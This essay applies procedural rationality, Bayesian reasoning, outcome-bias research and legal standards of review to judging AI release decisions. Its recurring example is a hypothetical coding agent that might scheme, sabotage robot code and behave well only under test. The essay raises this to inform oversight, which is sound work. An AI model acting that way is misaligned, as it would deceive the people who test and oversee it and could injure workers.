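# Judging AI deployment decisions by their process when outcomes cannot be predicted

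## What it means to judge a decision by its process

Judging a decision by its process means evaluating how people made it, regardless of how it turned out. The evaluator asks what they tried to find out, which options they compared, and why they stopped looking when they did. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1978, gave the idea its best-known form, which he called procedural rationality. The idea matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because a company often has to decide whether to deploy a model when nobody can say how likely the model is to do serious harm.

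Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) work through one such decision in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. An invented company, RobotCorp, makes robots that share a workspace with people, and it wants an AI coding agent (a program, built on one of the most capable models, that writes software largely on its own) to write code for its products. They examine the risk of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its users did not give it. A scheming agent could slip a flaw into code that later controls a robot standing next to a worker. RobotCorp has no series of past cases from which to estimate how likely this is, and testing may not settle the matter, since a scheming agent would have reason to behave well under test. The developer that sells the agent faces the same question earlier, for all its customers at once.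 Both still have to decide whether to deploy the agent, even though they lack an estimate of that probability.

### Two ways of being rational

Simon's 1976 paper *From substantive to procedural rationality* separates two ideas that had both been called rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits given goals within given conditions and constraints. On this definition, only the actor's goals and the environment determine which behaviour is rational. Behaviour is procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation", so its rationality depends on the process that produced it. In *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*, Simon (1978) restated procedural rationality as the effectiveness of people's procedures for choosing, given human cognitive powers and limits. This version is more useful to a reviewer, meaning anyone who judges a deployment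 decision, such as a board, an auditor, a regulator, a court or an outside evaluator.

Simon's example of substantive rationality is a diet. Someone knows the price and composition of every food and wants the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals and keeps calories between a minimum and a maximum. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the quantities of each food and p₁, p₂ and so on are their prices, the task is to minimize p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … while meeting every nutritional limit. This is a linear program, and the simplex algorithm is a standard method for solving it. The only correct answer is a diet that meets the limits at the lowest price, so a lucky guess at it is as good as a computed answer, and a more expensive diet is wrong however carefully someone chose it.

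The travelling-salesman problem looks just as well defined: find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. A best route exists, and checking every route would find it. But with only 20 cities there are already about 60 million billion routes. Simon concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions, since there is no point in prescribing the best route to people who have no workable way of finding it. (Programs have since found provably shortest routes through some maps with tens of thousands of cities. They used cleverer procedures than enumeration, so the example has aged in Simon's favour.)

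Chess is closer to real life. Apart from catalogues of openings, chess books teach procedures for spotting the features that matter in a position, deciding what to calculate about them, and choosing which moves to examine more closely. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot and those who followed him found that an expert rarely considers as many as 100 branches before moving, draws on a large memory of familiar patterns, and stops when a move looks good enough. Chess programs now outplay every human, although Simon once remarked that any strong club player could beat every program then in existence. Programs also win by searching well, and nobody has computed perfect play.

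Simon's next argument, which matters most for AI releases, concerns ignorance rather than limits on computing. The substantively right act depends on the environment, which for most real choices includes the future. Simon argued that when people cannot predict the relevant part of the future accurately, they cannot behave in a substantively rational way. They can only adopt a rational procedure for choosing, which includes a rational procedure for forecasting. In his example, a producer decides how much to make, and the right quantity depends on the price the market will actually reach. If unpredictable shocks move that price, the producer has to settle for a forecasting method that is right on average. A reviewer can check whether the method was sound before anyone knows the price.

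Decision theory seems to give a single right answer even when the future is unknown, which is to take the action with the highest expected utility. To calculate an action's expected utility, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Simon objected in 1978 that this calculation generally needs the full shape of the probability distribution, and that people depart from it even in simple experiments. In *Bounded Rationality in Social Science*, Simon (2000) also questioned where the probabilities come from. He suggested that people who are unsure about the world should be even less sure about the distribution of future events than about its average. This is most of the difficulty for RobotCorp. Its managers could assign a 1 per cent chance to scheming and do the multiplication correctly, but they would still have to defend the 1 per cent by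 explaining how somebody arrived at it.

### Bounded rationality and satisficing

Simon is better known for another phrase, bounded rationality, which first appeared in print in 1957 and is often confused with procedural rationality. It began as a claim about people's limits. A perfectly rational chooser would list every possible action, work out all the consequences of each, and rank them. Real people have too little knowledge and computing power to finish any of those steps. Barros (2010), in *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality*, argues that bounded rationality is therefore a negative concept, describing what people cannot do, while procedural rationality is the positive one, describing how they instead search for options and stop by some rule.

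Simon himself drew this distinction a little less neatly. Barros concedes that Simon kept using the older phrase for both, and in 2000 Simon included the quality of both the process and the outcome under bounded rationality. The distinction is still worth keeping for judging decisions. Every board has limited time and knowledge, so those limits are not grounds for excusing or condemning a board until somebody describes what it did within them.

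Simon's main account of what people do is satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a set level of acceptability and then stopping. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, illustrates it with a shopper who wants an apple that is ripe, unblemished, medium-sized and under three dollars a pound. The shopper looks at apples one at a time and buys the first that meets these criteria. The level of acceptability can also change during the search. In Simon's example of a house sale, offers arrive one after another and soon expire, and the seller gradually adjusts the price they consider acceptable based on the offers so far.

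A company that keeps working on a model until it clears a safety threshold, and then ships it, is satisficing too, but it is less clear whether it should. Thorstad doubts that the method suits institutions as well as it suits individuals. Institutions usually face higher stakes. It is reasonable to settle for a satisfactory apple after a few seconds, but it may not be reasonable to choose an apple orchard that way. Institutions can also often gather more evidence before they choose, and a group of people with different priorities may never agree on what counts as satisfactory. All of this holds for a large AI developer. Lowering the threshold is also harder to defend in this setting. A house seller who lowers the asking price after a month of poor offers is being sensible, but a developer that lowers its safety threshold because successive versions of a model keep missing it would need to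 justify the change.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

How far deciders can rely on calculation depends on what they don't know. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) drew the classic distinction between "risk", which is uncertainty that people can measure, and "uncertainty", the kind they cannot. A firm that knows the odds of every outcome does not need to know how any single venture will go, because over a large number of ventures the losses become a fixed cost. Knight wrote that people who don't know the odds act on opinion, which may be well or badly founded.

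RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* uses the example of the Thames Estuary 2100 project, which had to plan London's flood walls a century ahead. Walls that were too low would leave historic districts open to flooding, and walls that were too high would waste billions of pounds, but climate models could not reliably predict local conditions that far out.

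Applied to AI, these definitions would put different harms from the same release into different classes. How often a model gets routine questions wrong is largely a matter of risk, because the developer can test it on many thousands of typical questions and count the errors. The count stays useful as long as customers ask similar questions. The everyday bugs of RobotCorp's coding agent are also a risk. How many people will use the model to break into computer systems, and how successfully, is closer to Knight's uncertainty, because the event is easy to describe but there is no record from which to calculate the odds for a model with new abilities. Scheming, such as deliberate sabotage by RobotCorp's coding agent, falls under deep uncertainty, because specialists disagree about how it would arise, what would count as evidence of it, and how heavily to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against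 ordinary benefits.

The kind of evidence a safety argument can use depends on the level of uncertainty. Barrett and colleagues compared the RobotCorp case with a far more speculative one, the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They found that when uncertainty is low, developers can base a safety argument on direct measurements of the system. When uncertainty is very high, the argument may have to rest on structural and theoretical reasoning, which itself needs support.

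Disagreement about values is a bigger problem for Simon's scheme than unknown probabilities are. His definition of substantive rationality takes the goals as given, and Barros notes that he regarded the choice of ends as a question of value that science could not settle. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a paper on AI policymaking, places Simon in a tradition that treats policy as a technical decision process, and argues that this kind of reasoning reaches its limits when problems are ambiguous or contested. If people dispute what a release is for, or who may bear its dangers, appropriate deliberation has to include asking whose goals counted, which a company can fail to do even when it pursues its own goals with great skill.

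### What a deployment decision consists of

In a deployment decision, a company chooses to put an AI model into use, internally or externally, and sets the conditions for that use. A reviewer needs to know at least who made the decision, what evidence they used, and what options they had.

It matters who makes the decision, because their interests can differ from everyone else's. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) compares the decisions people make with an AI tool to the ones they would have made without it. The people who approved the tool may suffer badly from bad decisions that can be traced to it and gain little from good ones. So a deployment can have positive expected utility for the people it should help and strongly negative expected utility for those who must approve it. That would make deciders too cautious. Barrett and colleagues point to pressure in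 the other direction from the fast pace of AI development and the push to release systems. A reviewer therefore has to look at who made the decision before assuming either bias.

The evidence usually includes test results and a system card, which is the developer's summary of what a model can do and how it performed in testing. It may also include a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Barrett and colleagues warn that such documents are weaker evidence than they used to be, because there is less time for scrutiny when work is rushed and AI tools can now produce coherent-looking text that no human has understood. They also report that frontier developers do not currently give customers safety cases for the model itself, which a firm like RobotCorp could use in its own safety case.

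Besides releasing or refusing a system, a company can usually run a pilot, restrict who gets access, add monitoring or wait. Simon counted widening the range of options among the sensible responses to uncertainty. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a mathematical model of how firms adopt AI, shows why these intermediate options matter. A deployment that costs 8 and will certainly bring in 10 is worth 2, now or later. If it will instead bring in either 0 or 20, with equal chances, committing today is still worth 2 on average. But a firm that can wait until it learns which case holds will deploy only in the good one, which earns a profit of 12 half the time, or 6 on average. Greater spread around the same average leaves the value of immediate deployment unchanged and can raise the value of waiting or of a pilot with limited losses. The model assumes known probabilities and a firm that seeks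 profit, so it does not fully apply to a developer facing deep uncertainty about harm to the public. It still gives a reviewer good reason to ask whether the deciders considered options between release and refusal.

### From describing choices to judging them

Simon was mainly describing how people choose. Chess players stop at a good-enough move, but this does not show that they ought to, still less that a company deserves praise or blame for a release. In 1978 Simon wrote that this kind of analysis could address either normative or descriptive questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry separates theories that describe what people decide, theories that recommend what they ought to decide, and theories that set the standard for evaluating the result. Philosophers disagree about whether human limits lower the standard itself or only excuse people who fall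 short of it.

Simon judges an act by the deliberation behind it. In *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, Thorstad prefers to judge the process and its product separately, because the two verdicts can differ. For example, a store's head of security has convincing proof of shoplifting after watching one hour of video, but watches the other sixteen hours anyway. The belief is well supported, but the inquiry was wasteful. Conversely, a sensible shortcut can lead to a belief that the person's total evidence contradicts. Separate verdicts suit the review of AI releases because a reviewer can then hold, without contradiction, that a company deliberated well and that the release was a mistake.

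Thorstad gives the verdict on the process so much weight because human limits mainly affect inquiry. Before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a person could easily believe it, but almost nobody could have proved it. If people ought to do only what they can do, nobody could reasonably demand the proof. He adds that when the verdict on a belief differs from the verdict on the inquiry behind it, the one on the inquiry is often fuller and fairer. He imagines a mother with unpaid bills and a house to heat who picks the brand of beans she recognises, although she could work out from the prices and weights she has noticed that another brand is cheaper. Her belief about the beans is mistaken, but she gave her attention to more important problems.

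This argument is a good defence of a person with little to spare who risks the price of a can of beans. It applies less well to a well-funded developer, which can buy more time and testing and whose errors may harm strangers. Judging a decision by its process also requires some way to tell whether the process is good. In one experiment that Simon describes, subjects guess the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70 per cent one symbol and 30 per cent another. Most look for a pattern and guess each symbol about as often as it appears, which makes them right 58 per cent of the time. Always naming the more common symbol would make them right 70 per cent of the time, and a long run of trials shows that this procedure is better. No comparable record exists for release procedures, because developers make few decisions about releasing a new kind of model and the worst outcomes are too harmful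 to sample. Deciding whether a release procedure is "appropriate", as Simon's definition requires, therefore depends on reasons to think that a given step would catch a given error, and on lessons from fields that have been reviewing dangerous decisions for longer.

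## When the outcome cannot show whether the decision was good

Reviewers usually start work after a release, when they already know how it turned out. Most releases cause no accident, but a few may. Before giving either result any weight, a reviewer should work out how much it can reveal about the care that went into the decision, which depends mainly on how rare the harm is.

### How much one release reveals

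Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer causes a catastrophe in 1 release in 1,000, and a careless developer causes one in 1 release in 100. A reviewer who does not know which kind of developer made a release starts by assuming a 50 per cent chance that the developer is careful.

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. To apply it, the reviewer multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the developer is careful divided by its probability if the developer is careless. A careful developer has a 99.9 per cent chance of a quiet release and a careless one has a 99 per cent chance, so the ratio for one quiet release is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. For n quiet releases in a row it is (0.999/0.99)ⁿ. For a catastrophe it is 0.001/0.01, or one tenth.

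| What the reviewer has seen | Odds that the developer is careful | Chance that the developer is careful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 quiet release | 1.009 to 1 | 50.2% |
| 100 quiet releases | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 326 quiet releases | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 catastrophe | 1 to 10 | 9% |

A quiet release is weak evidence that a developer is careful, because careless developers nearly always have quiet releases too. Catastrophes are rare for both kinds of developer, but careless developers are ten times as likely to have one, so a catastrophe is strong evidence of carelessness. With these figures, it would take 255 quiet releases to offset one catastrophe.

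The imbalance gets worse as the harm gets rarer. If the rates were 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, a catastrophe would count against the developer as much as before, but the reviewer would need about 32,700 releases without one to be 95 per cent sure that the developer was careful. Nobody can simply wait for a long record either, because even the careful developer in the first example has a 28 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe in 326 releases.

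The conclusion also depends on how confident the reviewer was beforehand. A reviewer who was 90 per cent sure that the developer was careful, perhaps after inspecting its testing, would be 47 per cent sure after a catastrophe, while one who was 99 per cent sure would still be 91 per cent sure.

The calculation makes a quiet record look more reassuring than it is, because it treats each release as a separate trial with a fixed risk. Ten releases of nearly the same model, tested in nearly the same way, are closer to one trial than to ten, and a record with weaker models may not apply to a model with new abilities. A release can also seem quiet because nobody has noticed a problem yet. If the coding agent at RobotCorp, the invented robot maker, had slipped a flaw into the robots' software, the release would look fine until somebody found the flaw or it injured a worker.

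### What an accident adds once the process is known

A catastrophe changes the reviewer's judgment a lot in this example because the reviewer does not know how the developer behaved. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, explain why this matters by dividing the relevant information into three classes. Actor information is what only the decision maker knew at the time, judge information is what only the evaluator knows afterwards, and joint information is what both know. The outcome is judge information, which the decision maker could not have used, so it has no direct bearing on how good the decision was. It can only be a clue to actor information that the evaluator is missing.

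If the reviewer of the catastrophe obtains every test result, message and set of minutes, and establishes beyond doubt that the developer was careful, the accident adds no information about the quality of the decision. It made carelessness more likely only while the reviewer did not know whether the developer had been careful. Similarly, a release without incident is not evidence of a good decision when the developer's files show that it skipped its tests.

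People can still learn about the world from the accident. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing from a deck of cards. Someone who doesn't know what proportion of the deck is red learns something from each draw, but someone who knows the deck is ordinary and puts each card back learns nothing. A new kind of AI model is like the unfamiliar deck. After a catastrophe, the next people to decide should consider the hazard more likely than they did before, and should ask whether a procedure that everyone considered careful has a flaw. Repeating the procedure unchanged could then be careless, even if using it the first time was not.

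In practice nobody knows the process fully, so an accident is nearly always some evidence about the quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey accept that a person who knows only the outcome can reasonably presume that a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident came from bad decisions. They add that outcomes deserve more weight when decision makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators, as a company that has just caused serious harm does. An accident is therefore a good reason to open an inquiry, but it should count for less as investigators learn what the decision makers knew and did.

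They also remark that people rarely set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. The same habit would be harmful for AI releases. On the figures above, a reviewer who looks only at accidents would miss 99 out of every 100 careless releases. Inspecting even a small random sample of the releases that caused no accident would catch some of the careless ones.

### Outcome bias

Evaluators tend to judge a decision by its outcome even when the outcome is no longer informative. This is outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision as better or worse depending on how it turned out. To demonstrate it, an experimenter must give people everything the decision maker knew and vary only the outcome.

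Baron and Hershey ran five experiments with students to test whether a decision's outcome affects how people judge it. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. When his physician chose the operation and it succeeded, the average rating was 0.85. When the man died, the average rating for the same choice was −0.05. Across all the matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, but those seven still gave higher ratings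 to decisions that turned out well.

The students could have had a sensible reason to consider the outcome, because medicine is complicated and a death might suggest that the physician had missed something the description left out. The third experiment mostly rules out this explanation by using bets on a fair roulette wheel. A man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated his decision to take the certain $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

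The bias also affected whom students would trust to choose for them. In the fifth experiment, 111 members of a class on decision making imagined that another student was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red, and the mix in the other was unknown. In one version, the other student drew red from the unknown deck, then switched to the half-red deck and won again, although the first red card was a reason to stay. In another, the student drew black from the unknown deck and sensibly switched, but lost again. After the two wins, 13 people became more willing to let this student choose for them and 1 became less willing. After the two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less willing, even though the student had reasoned better in this version.

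These samples were small, and in most of the experiments each student saw both versions of a case, so many remembered their first answer and repeated it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. In standard deviations, the gaps between success and failure are 1.10 and 0.77, which are large by the usual standards of psychology.

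The bias also appeared among people who said that they should not take the outcome into account, with an effect of 0.64. This group had only 44 people, and the plausible range for the effect is 0.21 to 1.08. Most people in the larger sample thought that outcomes should count, whereas nearly all of the students Baron and Hershey asked in their first experiment rejected using them. A reviewing panel might therefore contain some members who judge by results on principle and others who do it without meaning to. The replication used a single medical story, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a panel reading a technical file.

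One explanation is that people pay more attention to the arguments that the outcome supports. After a patient dies in surgery, the risk of death seems a more important argument than it did before. To test this, Baron and Hershey asked people to rate the importance of each argument. They found the expected shift for some kinds of decision but not others, so this is at best a partial explanation. Hindsight bias, a related error, makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was.

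Knowing about outcome bias does not remove it. Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing a bad result from the decision maker's viewpoint at the time. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and others (2016) in which people showed less bias after the experimenters drew their attention to the decision makers' intentions. For an AI release, a more dependable precaution would be to have someone grade the decision on the day it is made and store the grade, because after a well-publicised accident it will be hard to find a reviewer who has not heard the result.

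### Does answering for the process improve judgment?

What people are held accountable for can also change how they decide. Under process accountability, they must justify how they reached a judgment, whatever its result, while under outcome accountability they answer only for the result. If process accountability made people decide badly, that would be a strong reason not to review AI releases this way.

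Most laboratory evidence supports judging people by their process. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments in which people who had to explain their methods put less additional money into failing investments, gave probabilities that better matched how often events happened, and searched for information more thoroughly. One proposed reason is that the stress of answering for results they cannot control may make people rigid, whereas those who answer for their methods know that a defensible approach will protect them.

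Patil and colleagues doubt that these findings transfer to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants did not know what their evaluators regarded as a good method, so they had to think broadly enough to satisfy almost anyone. Employees usually know what their evaluators want, so they can follow the approved procedure, say that they did, and stop thinking about whether it works. The experimenters may also have treated the two groups differently. Participants who were accountable for their process often expected an interview about their reasoning, which suggests respect, while some of those accountable for results were just offered a bonus for accuracy.

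Process accountability can also lead to paper compliance, in which people produce the required documents without letting them affect the decision. Outcome accountability can lead to cheating too, as when teachers judged on test scores tamper with the scores or managers with hiring targets manipulate the numbers. Patil and colleagues report a field study in which people favoured outcome accountability for groups they distrusted. American liberals tended to want it for corporate managers, and conservatives for public school teachers. When participants read that one of these groups had cheated under such a system, those who trusted the group blamed the system, while those who distrusted the group wanted the system made stricter. Arguments about AI companies could easily go the same way, with each side choosing a standard of accountability according to how much it trusts the companies.

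The strongest evidence against process accountability comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. In the tournament's fourth year, from August 2014 to June 2015, one of the competing research teams ran an experiment with 1,850 forecasters. The forecasters gave probabilities for up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and could update their estimates until each question closed. They all took the same 90-minute course, which taught them, for instance, to look up how often similar events had happened.

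The researchers then randomly assigned forecasters to three groups. The outcome group was accountable only for accuracy, the process group only for the quality of its forecasting process, and the hybrid group equally for both. Half of the process score came from habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of the written explanations.

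The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives 75 per cent to the answer that turns out right, and 25 per cent to the other, scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored .28, the hybrid group .30 and the process group .33. On a question with two answers, a score of .28 corresponds to giving the right answer about 63 per cent, and .33 to giving it about 59 per cent. The gap was modest, and smaller between individual forecasters, but it widened as the season went on.

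It is hard to attribute this result to bad guidelines. They had improved accuracy in earlier years, and during the experiment, forecasters who reported using them more were more accurate in all three groups. Yet the group with the most reason to follow them did worst. The researchers interpret this to mean that outcomes contain useful lessons that no existing guideline captures, and that people who answer for results are freer to act on those lessons. However, the researchers had only one chance to design each system, so a better process score might have closed the gap.

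Process accountability did help people share what they knew. When other forecasters read an explanation from the process group, they changed their own predictions 10.6 per cent of the time, compared with 9.9 per cent for the hybrid group and 8.2 per cent for the outcome group. These changes improved accuracy 85 per cent of the time, whichever group had written the explanation. An AI company needs this kind of sharing, because the people who test a model are often not the people who decide whether to release it.

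### Why frequent feedback matters

The forecasters had many chances to learn from results. Over ten months they faced more than 130 questions, each with a clear answer, and members of the outcome group received new accuracy scores about three times a month. Someone who was consistently overconfident could find out by October and correct it by November. The researchers left open whether their finding would hold where people had fewer chances to learn.

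Suppose the careless developer in the earlier calculation is still ten times as dangerous as the careful one, but harm now follows 1 careful release in 50 and 1 careless release in 5. A reviewer who starts at even odds then needs only 15 releases without harm, instead of 326, to be 95 per cent sure that the developer is careful. When harms are common, the reviewer and a developer who is trying to improve can both learn from results soon enough to use them.

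Everyday errors that a developer can count, such as wrong answers and ordinary bugs, are of this kind. RobotCorp would find out within weeks whether the coding agent's bugs were becoming more common. It could reasonably hold the team that makes the agent to a target for bugs, and the tournament gives some reason to expect that this would work better than checking whether the team had followed its testing manual.

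Feedback on other harms is late or partial. A developer can count the misuse attempts it blocks, but it may never learn about the ones it misses. If people gradually come to rely too much on a model's advice, the effect could take years to appear and would be hard to trace to one release. A developer may get no feedback on sabotage by a model, or on a catastrophe that results from misuse, until it happens. For a long time, a developer could therefore meet an outcome target for these harms just by being lucky.

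Near misses are useful because they happen more often than the harms they warn of. If testers catch a model attempting sabotage in a trial, the developer learns something without anyone being hurt. But a company that punishes staff for near misses will probably hear about fewer of them, and a low count can mean either a safe model or weak testing. A reviewer therefore has to examine the company's process for finding near misses before interpreting the count.

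### Does a good process predict good results?

Reviewing the process makes the most sense if good processes tend to lead to better results. Researchers have looked for this connection in companies and governments.

Dean and Sharfman (1996), in *Does decision process matter?*, followed 52 strategic decisions in 24 companies. They tested whether procedural rationality and political behaviour affected a decision's success, after allowing for how favourable the business environment was and how well the company carried out the decision. They defined procedural rationality as gathering relevant information and relying on analysis of it, which is narrower than Simon's idea of appropriate deliberation. Decisions made this way tended to be more effective, and decisions in which managers pursued hidden agendas tended to be less effective.

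Two 1984 studies, one by James Fredrickson and the other by Fredrickson and Terence Mitchell, examined comprehensiveness, or how thoroughly executives gather and analyse information before a strategic decision. Firms with more comprehensive processes performed better in a stable industry but worse in an unstable one. For a follow-up, *Inertia And Creeping Rationality In Strategic Decision Processes*, researchers gave the same questionnaires to 45 firms in two industries in 1986 and found that the firms' decision processes had changed only modestly.

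Fredrickson and Mitchell reasoned that executives in a stable industry can identify the variables that matter and work out how they are connected. In an unstable industry, threats and opportunities keep changing, so a long analysis takes time but adds little understanding. AI development looks more like the unstable industry, so this is the most worrying finding for anyone who wants developers to deliberate at length. Other scholars have argued instead that managers in a turbulent environment need more information because their experience soon goes out of date.

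Forbes (2007), in *Reconsidering the Strategic Implications of Decision Comprehensiveness*, gives good reasons not to treat this dispute as settled. Researchers usually theorised about the quality of decisions but measured firm performance, which also depends on regulation and industry structure. Performance may also affect how a firm makes decisions, and studies that collect data at only one point in time cannot rule this out. Forbes also objects that "instability" mixes up uncertainty and ambiguity, which probably change the value of analysis in different ways. Some later studies found that instability made a difference, while others, including Dean and Sharfman's, looked for an effect and did not find one.

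In *Method in the madness?* (2021), a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier results), Codou Samba and colleagues concluded that the positive link between comprehensiveness and firms' results was probably an artefact of subjective measures of success. Miller and McKee reanalysed the evidence in *Decision comprehensiveness and the outcomes of firms* (2021) and disagreed. Outcome bias is one reason to take the worry seriously, because an executive who knows that a decision went well may remember it as more careful than it was. A questionnaire would then record a link between process and success that existed mainly in the executive's memory.

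The 1984 finding also concerns company performance, which is the wrong measure of success for a developer's release decisions. A firm that analyses slowly in a fast-moving market may lose sales to a quicker rival even if its choices were sound. Reviewers of AI releases mostly care about harm to other people. A delay that costs the developer revenue may still have been worthwhile for everyone else, unless it held back a useful safety fix.

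Governments offer a closer comparison because their most serious decisions are also rare and dangerous. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined how US presidents handled 19 crises after the Second World War. They checked each case for seven symptoms of defective decision making, such as failing to consider alternatives or to search properly for information. Outside experts rated how each crisis affected US vital interests and international conflict. Crises handled with more of these symptoms tended to end worse on both measures.

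The weak point of this research is the historical record. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, reexamined the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the best documented of the 19 cases. New evidence had shown that the sources behind the original assessment were incomplete, and Welch questioned both the study's conclusions and its criteria for a good process. If researchers could misjudge a crisis this well documented, an outside reviewer could also misjudge an AI company's meeting from its minutes. Historians also know how each crisis ended when they write about it, so outcome bias could affect the accounts that researchers use to score the process.

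Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied another 31 decisions, from 1975 to 1993, and asked 21 foreign policy experts to rate the results. The structure of the deciding group and the way it handled information were both related to how well the decisions turned out. Stress and lack of time mattered very little. This suggests that AI developers, who often decide under pressure from competitors, can still decide well if the group has a sound structure and handles evidence properly. But Schafer and Crichlow scored the process from case studies, so the same doubt about hindsight applies.

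Together, these studies make it more likely than not that careful deliberation helps on average. They are too small and too open to bias to show how much it helps or which steps help. A reviewer should therefore not treat a thorough file as a guarantee of safety.

### When to rely on results, process or both

The choice between judging by outcome and judging by process should depend on the harm, since one release can carry several different risks. For each harm, the reviewer can estimate how many comparable cases it would take to tell a careful developer from a careless one. If both developers would rarely cause the harm, the number of harm-free cases needed to go from even odds to 95 per cent confidence that the developer is careful is roughly 3 divided by the difference between their rates of harm. With rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, this gives about 330, close to the exact answer of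 326. If specialists cannot agree on even rough rates, the reviewer should assume that the record is too short to tell the two apart.

If the developer will soon have that many cases, gets clear results quickly and can correct mistakes at a tolerable cost, the reviewer should rely mainly on results. Most everyday errors meet these conditions. The reviewer still needs to check that the developer counts errors honestly, and may want written explanations so other teams can learn from them.

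If there are too few cases to judge by outcomes, or a single failure would be intolerable, the reviewer should rely on the process. A record without accidents should then earn the developer almost no credit. An accident should trigger a full inquiry and count against the developer until the inquiry is complete, especially if the developer withholds its records. Once the reviewer has established what the developer knew and did, they should judge the decision as they would have if no accident had happened. Whether the developer should still pay for the damage is a separate question.

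Between these cases, such as when misuse is common but the developer detects only part of it, the reviewer should judge both process and outcome. The hybrid group in the tournament did nearly as well as the outcome group and shared knowledge nearly as well as the process group. But Patil and colleagues warn that people who face two competing standards often concentrate on one and neglect the other. Separate verdicts for separate harms are safer than one blended score, which would let the supplier of RobotCorp's coding agent use a falling bug count to make up for a sabotage test it never ran.

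## How strictly to review: standards from the courts

A reviewer who judges a release by its process must decide how much to demand of that process. The reviewer could be lenient and accept any release that the board honestly considered, or be strict and insist that the developer justify each step with evidence. Judges face this choice when they assess decisions by directors, doctors or government agencies, who usually know more about the subject than the judges do. Lawyers use the term "standard of review" for how closely a reviewer examines a decision before accepting it. The standards below run roughly from lenient to strict. Judges developed all of them outside AI, so applying them to a release is an analogy.

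### Business decisions by directors

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts set much of the law on company boards. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Anyone who challenges the decision must rebut that presumption. *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule*, by the law firm RAM LLP, explains that the rule keeps courts from second-guessing independent directors who took due care, and focuses review on how the board reached its decision.

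Directors rarely lose lawsuits over their business decisions. According to Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, American Express's board gave up a tax benefit worth about $80 million in today's money and got nothing convincing in return, but a New York court did not hold the directors liable.

The best-known exception is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985. Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, a company that mainly leased railcars. In September 1980 he suggested that Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist, buy the company for $55 a share, when it was trading at about $38. Van Gorkom had based the price on what a buyer could finance with loans and had not established what the company was worth. Pritzker wanted an answer within three days. The board met on a Saturday with one day's notice, and most directors arrived without knowing why. They listened to Van Gorkom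 for 20 minutes and had no documents to study. He did not tell them how he had chosen the price or that he had proposed it himself. The chief financial officer, who had heard of the offer that morning, told them he thought the price was at the low end of the fair range. After about two hours the directors approved the sale. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago opera season, before he or any other director had read it.

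The court held that the directors had been grossly negligent, which is much worse than making an ordinary mistake. They had a duty to learn "all material information reasonably available to them" before deciding. The judges considered only what the directors could have known that Saturday, not what they found out over the next four months. The high price did not excuse them. The directors themselves believed that the stock market undervalued Trans Union, so an offer well above the market price was little evidence of the company's real worth. An AI company's board would make a similar mistake if it approved a model because it scored better than its predecessor on safety tests, when nobody had shown that the predecessor was safe.

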